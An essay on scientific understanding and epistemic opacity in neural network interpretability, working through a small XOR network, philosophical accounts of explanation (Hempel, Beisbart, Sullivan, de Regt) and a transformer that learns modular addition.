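# Scientific understanding and epistemic opacity in the interpretation of neural networks

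## What is known about a network and what is missing

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. People choose the general form of the function, and an automatic procedure called training then sets the numbers inside it using examples of a task. Networks made this way play Go better than any person, predict how proteins fold and answer questions in ordinary language. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and rerun any of its calculations exactly. Yet nobody can say, in general, why a large network gives the outputs it does.

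Well before neural networks became important, philosophers of science were asking what it is to understand something, how an explanation differs from a successful prediction, and when a computation is opaque to the people who rely on it. Paul Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Trained networks are a hard case for these ideas because the most common reason for not understanding something is that some of the facts are out of reach, and that reason does not seem to apply to them.

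### Parameters, activations and training

Networks consist of small computing units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number, called the bias, and passes the total, z, through a simple fixed function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). The simplest and perhaps most common function is max(z, 0), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

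A network's parameters are its weights and biases, though many researchers call all of them "weights". Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same for every input. A unit's activation is the number it passes on, and it can change with each input. The units form layers. The first layer works on the input, the next on the first layer's activations, and so on up to the output. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, but anyone who has the network can inspect them.

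Training usually begins with random parameters. The procedure runs the network on some examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and works out for each parameter whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process. No one decides at any step what a particular parameter is for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

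### A network with nine parameters

The exclusive-or task has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and the output should be 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. No single weighted sum can do this, and *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (Freedman, 2019) goes through the algebra. If the output were w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, b would have to be 0 to give the right answer with both inputs off, and w1 and w2 would each have to be 1 to give the right answer with only one on. With both on, the sum would then be 2 instead of 0. The weighted sum with the smallest squared error over the four cases outputs 0.5 every time. Adding layers of plain weighted sums does not help, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. A second layer becomes useful when the first layer's sums pass through a function with a bend,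 such as max(z, 0).

Two hidden units are then enough. Jurafsky and Martin give a solution, which they adapt from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues:

h1 = max(x1 + x2, 0)

h2 = max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network has nine parameters: four weights of 1 leading into the hidden units, their biases of 0 and −1, the output weights 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. These are all the cases there are:

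| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(−1, 0) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | max(1, 0) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | max(1, 0) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | max(2, 0) = 2 | max(1, 0) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The output is 1 in the two rows where exactly one input is on and 0 in the other two. This is because h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise, and the network subtracts two from the count when both are on.

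That sentence is in neither the nine parameters nor the table, so someone had to find it. A person who has it can say what to change for a different task. For example, replacing −2 with −1 makes the output 1 whenever at least one input is on. They can also say which changes do not matter. Doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it changes three parameters but leaves every output the same.

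The explanation also covers inputs that are not in the table. If both inputs are 0.5, the total is 1, h2 stays at 0, and the output is 1. Another formula that Freedman gives for the task, x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, is right in all four of the original cases but gives 0.5 for these inputs. It is also wrong as an account of what happens inside this network, because nothing in the network multiplies one input by the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve the term "explanatory faithfulness" for a match with the internal steps as well as the outputs.

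A person picked the parameters of this network, but training can find such values too, as a single parameter shows. Suppose only the last weight, v, still has to be learned, so that y = h1 + v·h2, and v starts at −1. The output is already correct in three of the four cases, because h2 is 0 in them and v has no effect. With both inputs on, the output is 2 + v, which is 1 instead of 0, and the squared error (2 + v)² is 1. The slope of that error is 2·(2 + v) = 2, so raising v would increase the error. The procedure lowers v by some fraction of the slope, say a tenth, to −1.2, and the squared error falls to 0.64. More steps bring v closer to −2. Counting is a person's description of the result and plays no part in the procedure. The task doesn't determine which description will fit, since Freedman trained small networks on it and they did not all arrive at the same kind of formula.

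### Features, circuits and mechanistic interpretability

A feature is a property of the input or the task that a network represents internally. In the tiny network, the activation h2 represents the feature "both inputs are on". A feature does not need its own unit. No hidden unit represents "exactly one input is on", but subtracting twice h2 from h1 shows whether it is true. Researchers call a fixed weighted sum of activations like this one a direction, because the activations of a layer are the coordinates of a point and the sum measures how far the point lies along a certain line.

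Directions matter in larger networks because single units there are hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe how one unit often responds strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, so a catalogue of units would be a poor guide to what the network represents. The vocabulary also causes trouble. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the property, such as a curve in an image, and sometimes for the internal part that carries it. Finding out which properties a network represents may not reveal where in its activations it represents them, or vice versa.

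A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable task. The tiny network is a single circuit. To check that a part plays the role assigned to it, researchers interfere with it and watch the output. Holding h2 at 0 leaves the output unchanged in three of the four cases and raises the output for two "on" inputs from 0 to 2. We would expect this if h2 corrects the count when both inputs are on. A change in any of the other three cases would have counted against that explanation.

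Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and causal steps that produce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it by four conditions that an explanation must meet. The explanation must concern the network itself, not surrounding software such as a search tool that a chatbot can use. It must also refer to things that exist in the network, follow the causal steps from input to output without a gap, and be possible to refute. The sentence about counting, with h1 and h2 filled in, meets all four conditions.

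### The same access to a language model

A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Most of the models behind today's AI assistants are transformers, which keep a long list of activations for each position in the text. Each layer adds to the values in those lists. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other positions. The other part works on each position separately, and in the original design it has the same form as the tiny network, with weighted sums, then max(z, 0), then weighted sums again. Apart from some exponentials and divisions in attention, the arithmetic is no harder than in the example, but there are billions of parameters instead of nine.

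A researcher with a model's files can read any parameter, record any activation, or hold a value fixed and run the model again. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. Companies keep the parameters of many commercial models private, which is an obstacle for outsiders, but the companies' own researchers can read every parameter and still cannot explain the models.

Nobody will ever list all of a language model's outputs in a table of cases, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. But it is still possible to write out the whole calculation for one text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. For the tiny network with both inputs on, the proof takes three lines: h1 = 2, h2 = 1, 2 − 2·1 = 0. For a model that uses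 a billion parameters on each token, the proof takes at least a billion multiplications, and a person who checked one every second without a break would need more than thirty years.

Length is only part of the problem, though. Someone who did get to the end would know that the output follows from the input and the parameters, but might still be unable to say which parts of the text mattered, what the model would do with a slightly different text, or which parameters to change to get a different answer. For the tiny network, the one sentence about counting was enough to answer all of these questions. No one has an explanation that does the same for a large language model, even one as long as a book.

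Researchers can explain pieces of such models. Barez and colleagues list, for example, circuits for comparing numbers and a pair of attention components that work together to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They also stress that each result covers little. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviour people care about unfolds over many, and a circuit that passes its tests may be only one of several routes by which the model reaches the same output. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the existing explanations as partial and limited to processes simpler than the high-level abilities that most need explaining.

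### An experimental science of a known formula

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "the strange science" because it does not fit the usual division between formal and natural sciences. Algebraists define objects exactly and prove things about them, while biologists observe objects that nobody defined and test guesses about how they work. A trained network is a function with an exact definition, yet researchers study it by observation and testing, as biologists do. In interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi write, "we pursue empirical methods to understand formalism", whereas physicists look for mathematics to describe what they observe.

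Researchers can measure a neural network without error and repeat every experiment exactly, which no biologist can do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researcher to a physicist who knew all the particles and forces in the universe and could move each atom at will. Even so, researchers have to posit features and then look for them, much as physicists once had to posit subatomic particles, because a list of parameters doesn't show which mixtures of activations matter.

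Researchers locate the gap using a scheme from David Marr's work on vision, which describes an information-processing machine at three levels. The top level is what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute, the middle level is the method, and the bottom level is the physical realisation. For the tiny network, the top level is "exactly one input is on", the middle is "count, and subtract two if both are on", and the bottom is the nine parameters and the hardware that does the sums. For a language model, researchers have essentially all of the bottom level and fragments of the other two.

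This diagnosis assumes that there is a method at the middle level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there usually is one when a network generalises, or does well on inputs that were not in its training data, because such success would be close to miraculous if the network had not picked up real regularities. This is a reasonable argument for some structure, but it does not show that the structure is short or that it covers everything the network does. They concede that a network may have memorised some of its answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. A correct account of the method could then be almost as long as the calculation it was meant to replace.

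Williams and colleagues question a different assumption, that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. Similarly, a division that helps an engineer control a model's outputs may be of little use to someone who wants to know how the model generalises. Neither worry matters much for a network with nine parameters, because its method is short and one way of dividing it is obviously convenient, but a researcher cannot assume either of these things about a network with billions.

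Even in the small case, however, a person can recite the full table of numbers without understanding the network. A second person, who can say that the network counts its inputs, has the same data but does understand it. What does the second person have that the first lacks, and can anyone acquire it for a language model with billions of parameters?

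## Explanation and prediction

A person who memorises the table of cases for the nine-parameter network can predict every output in it and still be unable to explain any of them. This is hard to reconcile with one of the most influential theories of scientific explanation. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that scientists explain an event by deriving it from general laws and the particular circumstances. A metal rod got longer, for example, because someone heated it and all metals expand when heated. Hempel held that explanations and predictions have the same logical form. The argument about the rod is an explanation if we already know that the rod got longer, but someone who knows the law and sees a rod going into a fire can use the same argument to predict that it will.

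### Predictions that explain nothing

A sharp fall in a barometer reading is a good sign that a storm is coming. If we treat it as a law that storms follow such falls, we can derive a storm from the law and today's reading, but the reading doesn't explain the storm. Low air pressure causes both, and pushing the needle down by hand would not change the weather. Hempel's defenders can reply that this rule is not a real law, because it fails whenever the barometer is faulty.

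The flagpole example shows that a derivation can have the form Hempel required of an explanation without explaining anything. When the sun is at an angle a above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan a on level ground. With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and the pole's height helps to explain the shadow's length. We can also use the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the same laws of optics to derive that the pole is 10 metres tall. This second derivation has the form Hempel required too, but the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height.

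A derivation can also include something that makes no difference to the outcome. Salt under a magician's spell dissolves in water every time, so the rule "all enchanted salt dissolves" gives perfect predictions, but the spell plays no part in why the salt dissolves. Henry Kyburg raised this objection in 1965.

Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, accepts the half of Hempel's thesis on which, if we can explain an event, we could have used the explanation to predict it, or at least to say how likely it was. Beisbart rejects the other half because an argument that predicts an event needs some further quality to explain it. Philosophers disagree about what that quality is.

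### Causes, unification and mechanisms

A causal explanation identifies what brought an event about, so that a change in the cause would have changed the event. On this account, the flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, whereas the shadow lengthens later in the day without changing the pole. A unifying explanation derives the event by a pattern of argument that also covers many others. The Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids unify in this way because scientists apply them to the weather and to quite different systems. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a mechanism for the heated rod that the law about metals leaves out: the rod's atoms vibrate more strongly, so the average space between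 them grows and the rod gets longer.

Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies mechanistic explanation to neural networks ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Researchers first decompose the system, which can mean dividing the network into parts or its task into smaller tasks. They then localise each smaller task by finding the part that performs it. Finally, they can recompose the parts into a working model to test whether such parts, arranged in this way, would do what the network does. In the nine-parameter network, h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 detects when both are on, and the formula h1 − 2·h2 combines their outputs.

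Rabiza's larger example is work by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI on InceptionV1, an image classifier with some units that respond to curves. The team sorted the units in the first five convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters all over the image) into families, and traced the weights between families back to the input. They found that filters for simple striped patterns feed into units for rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves and then into full curves. They also set out to write this method by hand into a new network. They would have learned much less from a heat map of the pixels that most affected an output. Rabiza holds that such maps aid decomposition but do not amount to a mechanistic explanation.

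### The same sums by different steps

If a hand-built curve detector works, the proposed method is sufficient for detecting curves, but the original network might still use a different one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness also covers the internal steps. An explanation has it, over a set of inputs, to the extent that the values it gives for each stage of the calculation are close to the network's activations at the corresponding layers.

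Two machines can add whole numbers from 0 to 999 in different ways. One has a lookup table with an entry for each of the 1,000,000 possible pairs. The other adds column by column, as children learn to do at school. For 478 + 256, it works out 8 + 6 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1, then 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, writes 3 and carries 1, then 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, to get 734. The first machine reads 734 from its table. Both machines give the correct sum for every pair, so "it adds the columns and carries" is a behaviourally faithful explanation of both, but it is explanatorily faithful only to the one that carries.

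The two machines behave differently when someone interferes with them or goes beyond the original range, so checking all million sums would not reveal these differences. If we hold the carry from the units column at 0, the column adder gives 724 instead of 734, while the lookup table has no carry to hold. If a fault makes the column adder treat 8 + 6 as 15, it gets 29,701 of the million sums wrong, because that many pairs have an 8 above a 6 in at least one column. A wrong entry in the table makes only one sum wrong. The table has no answer for numbers above 999, whereas the column method only needs more columns.

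Activations in a trained network are unlabelled, so a researcher has to show that a pattern of them represents a carry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The pattern must contain information about whether there is a carry. The network must use this information, so that removing it makes the sums less accurate. It must also be possible for the pattern to be wrong. For example, if we copy the pattern from a sum with a carry in the units column into the sum 412 + 256, which has none, the network should answer 678 instead of 668. A pattern that passes only the first test could be like the barometer, a reliable sign of something it does not cause. Even if a pattern passes all three tests, more than one explanation may fit the network.

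### Does a network contain an explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast interpretability with treating a network as an oracle. We may trust an oracle because it has been right before, but it gives no reasons we could examine. They call a network that generalises a "proto-explainer" because, in their view, its internal steps implicitly explain its outputs, and researchers can extract that explanation. Without some structure of this kind, an explanation could be faithful only to the outputs.

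Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, denies that a neural network literally has an internal model. He takes a model to be something that a conscious agent uses to find things out, and he doubts that today's networks are such agents. On his view, talk of a network's internal model is figurative and means that people who interpret the network in the right way may get ideas for new models of their own.

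Some of this disagreement is about the word "model". Changing a carry pattern changes the sums whether or not the pattern belongs to a model, and a researcher can be right or wrong about how they change. Boge's objection is stronger against the idea that an explanation already exists and only needs to be extracted. The column adder's steps would explain its sums, but nobody has that explanation until someone has described the steps correctly.

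Agreeing on a test is much harder when the label is "belief" or "intention" instead of "carry". Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticise researchers who match feature directions or circuits in language models to everyday psychological categories such as these. They consider the internal methods too fragile to support the conclusions alone, and want researchers to combine them with severe tests of behaviour in many realistic contexts. For instance, if a direction corresponds to an intention to deceive, it should accompany deceptive behaviour in situations quite unlike those in which researchers found it. This is compatible with the example of the adding machines. Researchers cannot infer the steps behind outputs from a fixed set of questions, but they can test a claim about those steps by checking what it implies for behaviour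 elsewhere.

### Explaining the world by means of a network

A faithful explanation of a network may not explain anything beyond the network. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* mentions an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The snow explains why the network answers "wolf", but not what makes an animal a wolf. Scientists mostly use networks to study other things, and they want to know whether a successful network helps them understand those things.

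Weather forecasting shows why this is difficult. Beisbart describes how Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks in 2021 to make global forecasts of four variables, including the temperature two metres above the ground. The networks received the variables' values at two earlier times and some background data on terrain and sunlight, but almost no scientific knowledge about the weather. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, and later networks have done better than conventional models. Conventional simulations have the Navier–Stokes equations built in, but no one put any such law into these networks, and training them does not reveal whether they contain one.

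Boge argues that neural networks predict without explaining. In the equation for a weight bouncing on a spring, each symbol stands for something, such as the position of the weight or the friction that slows it down. In a network, people give a meaning to the inputs and outputs before training starts, but the parameters are just numbers that the training procedure adjusts, and the network predicts equally well whether or not anyone ever finds a meaning for them. Boge calls such models instrumental. Instrumental models existed before neural networks. The Rydberg formula, 1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²), gives the wavelengths λ of the light that hydrogen emits, where R is a constant and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, with n₂ the larger. It was accurate decades before Niels Bohr's model of the atom offered a reason why hydrogen emits only those wavelengths.

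Boge distinguishes this lack of meaning from a lack of realism. Economists and physicists often explain things using models with false assumptions, but those models still contain claims about the world that could be true or false. He accepts that people can learn about the world from a network if they know what its inputs and outputs mean, establish what the trained network represents, and use other knowledge to connect that to an underlying mechanism. He expects the most trouble when a network trained without labels identifies a new kind of phenomenon for which scientists have no concepts yet.

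His argument shows that a network does not explain anything merely because it predicts well, but it does not rule out that the parameters have a meaning we could find. In the nine-parameter network, for example, h2 meant "both inputs are on". Beisbart similarly holds that a network's variables may carry explanatory information about the world even though they are easiest to describe as parts of a network.

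### Sullivan on the missing evidence

Sullivan instead attributes the difficulty to a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject, which she calls "link uncertainty". She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he first worked out with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule allows coins to stay where they are in a minority. The model explains how segregation could arise without institutional racism, but not how it did arise in any real city. Examining the program more closely would not help, because the missing evidence was about why people move house, and some of it arrived only years later.

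She then compares three neural networks that are, in her judgement, equally opaque. One, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214 others for 78 conditions, and it raised predictive accuracy by 15%. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected that, because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, one can infer little about a patient from the fact that they were tested. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, and concludes that it gives only limited understanding of why people fall ill.

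Another network identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Sullivan thinks people can gain more understanding from this one, since dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The remaining network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each of two people, one gay and one straight, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with such hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

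If the three networks are equally opaque but give different amounts of understanding, opacity cannot explain the difference. This is a good argument, but a comparison that holds opacity fixed cannot show what would happen if opacity changed. Dermatologists might learn much more from a less opaque melanoma network. Sullivan accepts that people can learn very little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs, and she relies on heat maps and similar methods to rule out networks that rely on the snow. So even her account requires some knowledge of a model's internal workings, and the dispute is about how much is needed.

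### Discovery and justification

Eamon Duede, who co-wrote the paper on behavioural evidence, thinks philosophers worry too much about opacity because they overlook what many scientists do with networks. He uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they establish whether the ideas are right. Opacity is a problem if a doctor acts on a network's diagnosis, because the output itself then needs justification, but not if a scientist uses an output only as a hint about where to look.

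His clearest case comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and its accuracy of about 78% was far too high for chance. They then identified the three measurements that affected the predictions most. They used these to form a conjecture, found counterexamples, and proved a corrected version. The proof does not rely on the network, so its validity does not depend on where the idea came from.

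Duede is right that an opaque network can lead to knowledge that is not opaque at all, and Beisbart calls the usefulness of networks in discovery uncontroversial. But the mathematical example cannot settle whether a network explains anything, because the mathematicians got their understanding from the theorem and its proof, both of which they had to produce themselves. When scientists have a network's forecast and no theory to replace it, whether the network explains anything is still an open question.

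### Beisbart's conditions

Beisbart tries to answer this question without choosing between the rival theories of explanation. In what he calls the simple setting, scientists have trained an ordinary network and used it to predict some event, but know little about what goes on inside it. To judge whether they understand why the event happens, he draws five conditions from existing accounts of understanding. The table applies them to someone who has trained a weather network and used it to forecast a thunderstorm.

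| To understand why the storm happens, a person needs | Someone who has only trained and run the network has |
|---|---|
| an explanation, with a law, cause, mechanism or unifying pattern in it and nothing irrelevant | a calculation that may or may not contain one |
| an explanation that is correct, at least in its main respects | a record of accurate forecasts |
| to accept the explanation | at most, a belief that the network contains some explanation |
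| a good reason to accept it | the same record, which correlations alone could produce |
| the ability to reason with it, for example about slightly different conditions | the option of running the network again with different inputs |

The first row already raises a problem. We can write the forecast as an argument: the atmosphere was in a certain state this morning, it changes over time as the network's function describes, and so there will be a storm tonight. The second premise contains the whole network, and a scientist in the simple setting cannot tell whether it breaks down into laws of physics. The network may also output a long list of temperatures and pressures, and much of what goes into calculating them makes no difference to whether there is a thunderstorm. This resembles the case of the enchanted salt, where the spell is irrelevant, except that no one has yet worked out which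 parts of the network's calculation are irrelevant.

A possible counterexample is a network that Lemos and colleagues trained in 2023 on the orbits of the planets. When they looked for a simple formula that matched its internal values, they found Newton's law of gravitation. So the network seems to have contained the explanation of the orbits. Beisbart replies that the researchers had designed it so that certain parts would represent forces between bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws. He describes the result as "explanation in, explanation out". Recovering the law of gravitation and the masses of the planets was still an achievement, but the method depends on already knowing what sort of explanation to expect.

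Beisbart has no objection in principle to treating a network's success alone as evidence that it contains an explanation, provided the network succeeds over an extremely broad range of cases. He thought the networks of 2025 typically had too narrow a range for this. He also rejects the proposal that networks offer a new kind of explanation with its own standards. If reproducing a phenomenon were enough to explain it, there would be no difference between explaining it and describing it.

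He concludes that scientists in the simple setting typically do not understand why the predicted event happens, though they might if they learned more about the network. He accepts that networks help in other ways, particularly when scientists run them many times. Knüsel and Baumberger, for example, used a machine learning model, though not a neural network, to reproduce the rise in global temperature. The model succeeded when they included human influence on the climate and failed when they left it out, which suggests that people are at least a partial cause of the rise. This inference is safe only if no other relevant factor changes along with human influence, and researchers need prior knowledge of the climate to be confident of that.

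This also gives him a reply to Sullivan. Even if strong evidence linked Deep Patient to real diseases and showed that it tracks the right correlations, doctors might still be unable to say why a particular patient is ill. For Beisbart, they would lack a description of what the network does with its information, in terms of the world that the information is about. Mechanistic interpretability tries to provide something close to this, but here the features and steps must also correspond to causes or laws outside the network. On this view, explaining a network is usually necessary for explaining the world with it but not sufficient, as the classifier that relied on snow shows.

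### A trade-off in neuroscience

Even a full description of a neural network might be too complicated to be useful. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2021) that neuroscientists face a trade-off between prediction and understanding. Her examples are models that infer arm movements from activity in the brain's motor cortex. A 1986 method by Georgopoulos and colleagues gives each neuron a preferred direction of movement and adds these directions together, weighting each by how active the neuron is. Chirimuuta calls models like this "highly intelligible, representationally inaccurate but surprisingly useful". Sussillo and colleagues used a neural network for a similar task in 2012, and she describes such models as "non-linear, opaque but predictively accurate". She argues that even if neuroscientists could write out the network's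 equations by hand, the equations would have far too many terms for the model to be as intelligible as the older one.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, agree that more accurate models may be harder to understand, but deny that neuroscientists therefore understand the brain less. They argue that Chirimuuta conflates how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps people understand something else. Someone could grasp the 1986 method in an afternoon but learn little from it about how the motor cortex works, because its assumptions are false. They might learn more from a complicated network that takes years to interpret. Neuroscientists also combine what they learn from many models and experiments, so no single model has to be simple enough to provide the understanding alone.

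The distinction is sound, and it shows that better prediction does not always reduce understanding. But Crook and Kästner add the condition that interpreting the complicated model has to be feasible. If no one can interpret it, neuroscientists who switch to the network gain accuracy but lose a model they could at least reason with. Whether a model is too complicated to reason with depends partly on its users' skills, so it cannot be determined just by counting the terms in the model's equations.

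## Understanding as intelligibility

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt centres his account of understanding on the skills of a theory's users. He distinguishes understanding a phenomenon, which means having an adequate explanation of it, from understanding a theory, which means being able to use it. Scientists build their explanations out of theories, so they cannot understand a phenomenon through a theory they are unable to use.

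### De Regt's criteria

In *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of de Regt's 2017 book, Lawler quotes de Regt's main criterion, that scientists understand a phenomenon exactly when it has an explanation that is "based on an intelligible theory", does not contradict itself and is empirically adequate, meaning it fits the observations. De Regt defines intelligibility as "the value that scientists attribute to the cluster of qualities of a theory" that make the theory easier to use. The main qualities are that people can visualise the theory, that it appeals to causes and that it unifies different phenomena. Simplicity also counts, and a theory does not need all of these qualities.

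De Regt also offers a test, which Höhl quotes in *Scientific Understanding* (2024): a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a certain context if they "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

His example is the kinetic theory of gases, according to which a gas consists of molecules flying about in all directions, and its pressure comes from their collisions with the walls of its container. If we heat a gas in a closed vessel, its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. We can see this without solving an equation, and need a calculation only to find out how much the pressure rises. The number of hits per second and the force of each hit both grow in proportion to the speed, so molecules that move 10% faster produce 21% more pressure. The same picture, unlike a table of pressures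 at different temperatures, also lets us predict that pushing in a piston at constant temperature will raise the pressure, because the molecules then have less far to travel between walls.

### Skill and context

The picture helps only people who can already reason about moving bodies. In the interview *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (Brain Inspired, 2025), de Regt traces his account to a dispute of the 1920s. Erwin Schrödinger complained that Werner Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics, which consisted of abstract matrix calculations, was unintelligible because nobody could picture what it described. Heisenberg and others used it anyway. De Regt concludes that visualisation is a tool that suits many scientists but that others can do without. The test comes from a remark in Heisenberg's paper on the uncertainty relations.

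Standards of intelligibility also change over time. Christiaan Huygens could follow the mathematics of Newton's theory of gravitation but could not accept a force that acts at a distance. Later physicists accepted it. The physicist Ernst Mach thought this showed that intelligibility is only familiarity. De Regt disagrees, because a reader can be familiar with a term and still be unable to use it.

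If de Regt is right, whether an explanation of a network is intelligible depends on who is using it. An explanation in terms of waves and frequencies might be easy for an electrical engineer to use but useless to a doctor who relies on the same network.

### Knowledge or abilities?

Other philosophers think that understanding is a kind of knowledge. According to Kareem Khalifa, a person understands why something happens if and only if they know that some particular thing explains it. Höhl explains that, for Khalifa, one person understands better than another if they grasp more of the correct explanations and the relations between them, or if their grasp is more like scientific knowledge, which requires comparing an explanation with plausible rivals. Michael Strevens holds the related view that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp a correct explanation of it.

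Alison Hills instead describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, which include following someone else's explanation, putting it into one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Someone who has heard from an expert how a network works may know the explanation but be able to do no more than repeat it.

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, discusses a student who has memorised from a book why heavy objects fall no faster than light ones. The case suggests that knowing a correct explanation is not enough for understanding. Against the view that understanding requires abilities, Kelp imagines a being that knows everything but cannot draw inferences. It seems to understand everything, though it can do nothing with what it knows. Kelp proposes that full understanding is complete and well-connected knowledge, and that we are right to say someone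 understands a thing when they know enough about it to perform whatever task matters in the context.

For research on networks, these views disagree less than it might seem, because no researcher is omniscient and one with well-connected knowledge of a network will normally be able to use that knowledge. The evidence we should look for still depends on the view. On Khalifa's, we should check whether researchers have the correct explanation and have ruled out others, while on Hills's, we should test how they handle a new case.

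### A sign of intelligibility

Lawler finds de Regt's proposal promising but raises several objections. One is that the criterion requires only that an explanation exists, whereas understanding also requires someone to take up the explanation. De Regt does not say how many scientists must have access to it. If a program wrote a correct explanation of a network into a file that nobody opened, for example, it would be odd to say that science now understood the network. Another objection is that de Regt says understanding comes in degrees, but his criterion is all or nothing.

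Lawler's most important objection is that we cannot use De Regt's test to determine in general whether a theory is intelligible. De Regt presents passing the test as a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails may still be intelligible in some other way. Lawler adds that the test seems to describe a manifestation of intelligibility rather than a condition for it. Scientists can foresee the consequences of the kinetic theory because its qualities make it easy for them to use, just as people can speak a language fluently because they know it.

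This seems right, and it affects how much we can infer from a pass. A person could memorize and recite a list of a theory's consequences without being able to use the theory. The test is still valuable as a sign of understanding, especially when the person has not met the consequences before. De Regt and his colleagues have since begun to develop a benchmark from questions of this kind.

### A network that adds on a circle

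*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the best-understood trained networks, a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. Addition modulo 12 works like a clock, where 8 + 6 is 2 because we subtract 12 from 14. The network does the same with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

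Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network represents each number as a rotation and adds the angles. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The angles add up to 420 degrees, or a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.

The network works with coordinates, though, not with angles. It represents a number at angle A by two values, cos A and sin A, and two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

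cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). Putting them into the identities gives (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by cos(A + B − C), where C is the answer's angle. The score is 1 for the right answer, 2; 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3; and −1 for 8, on the opposite side of the clock.

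With 113 numbers on one circle, an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's 1. The network avoids this problem by using five circles with different spacings, at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency 14, for instance, going from one number to the next takes 14/113 of a full turn. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

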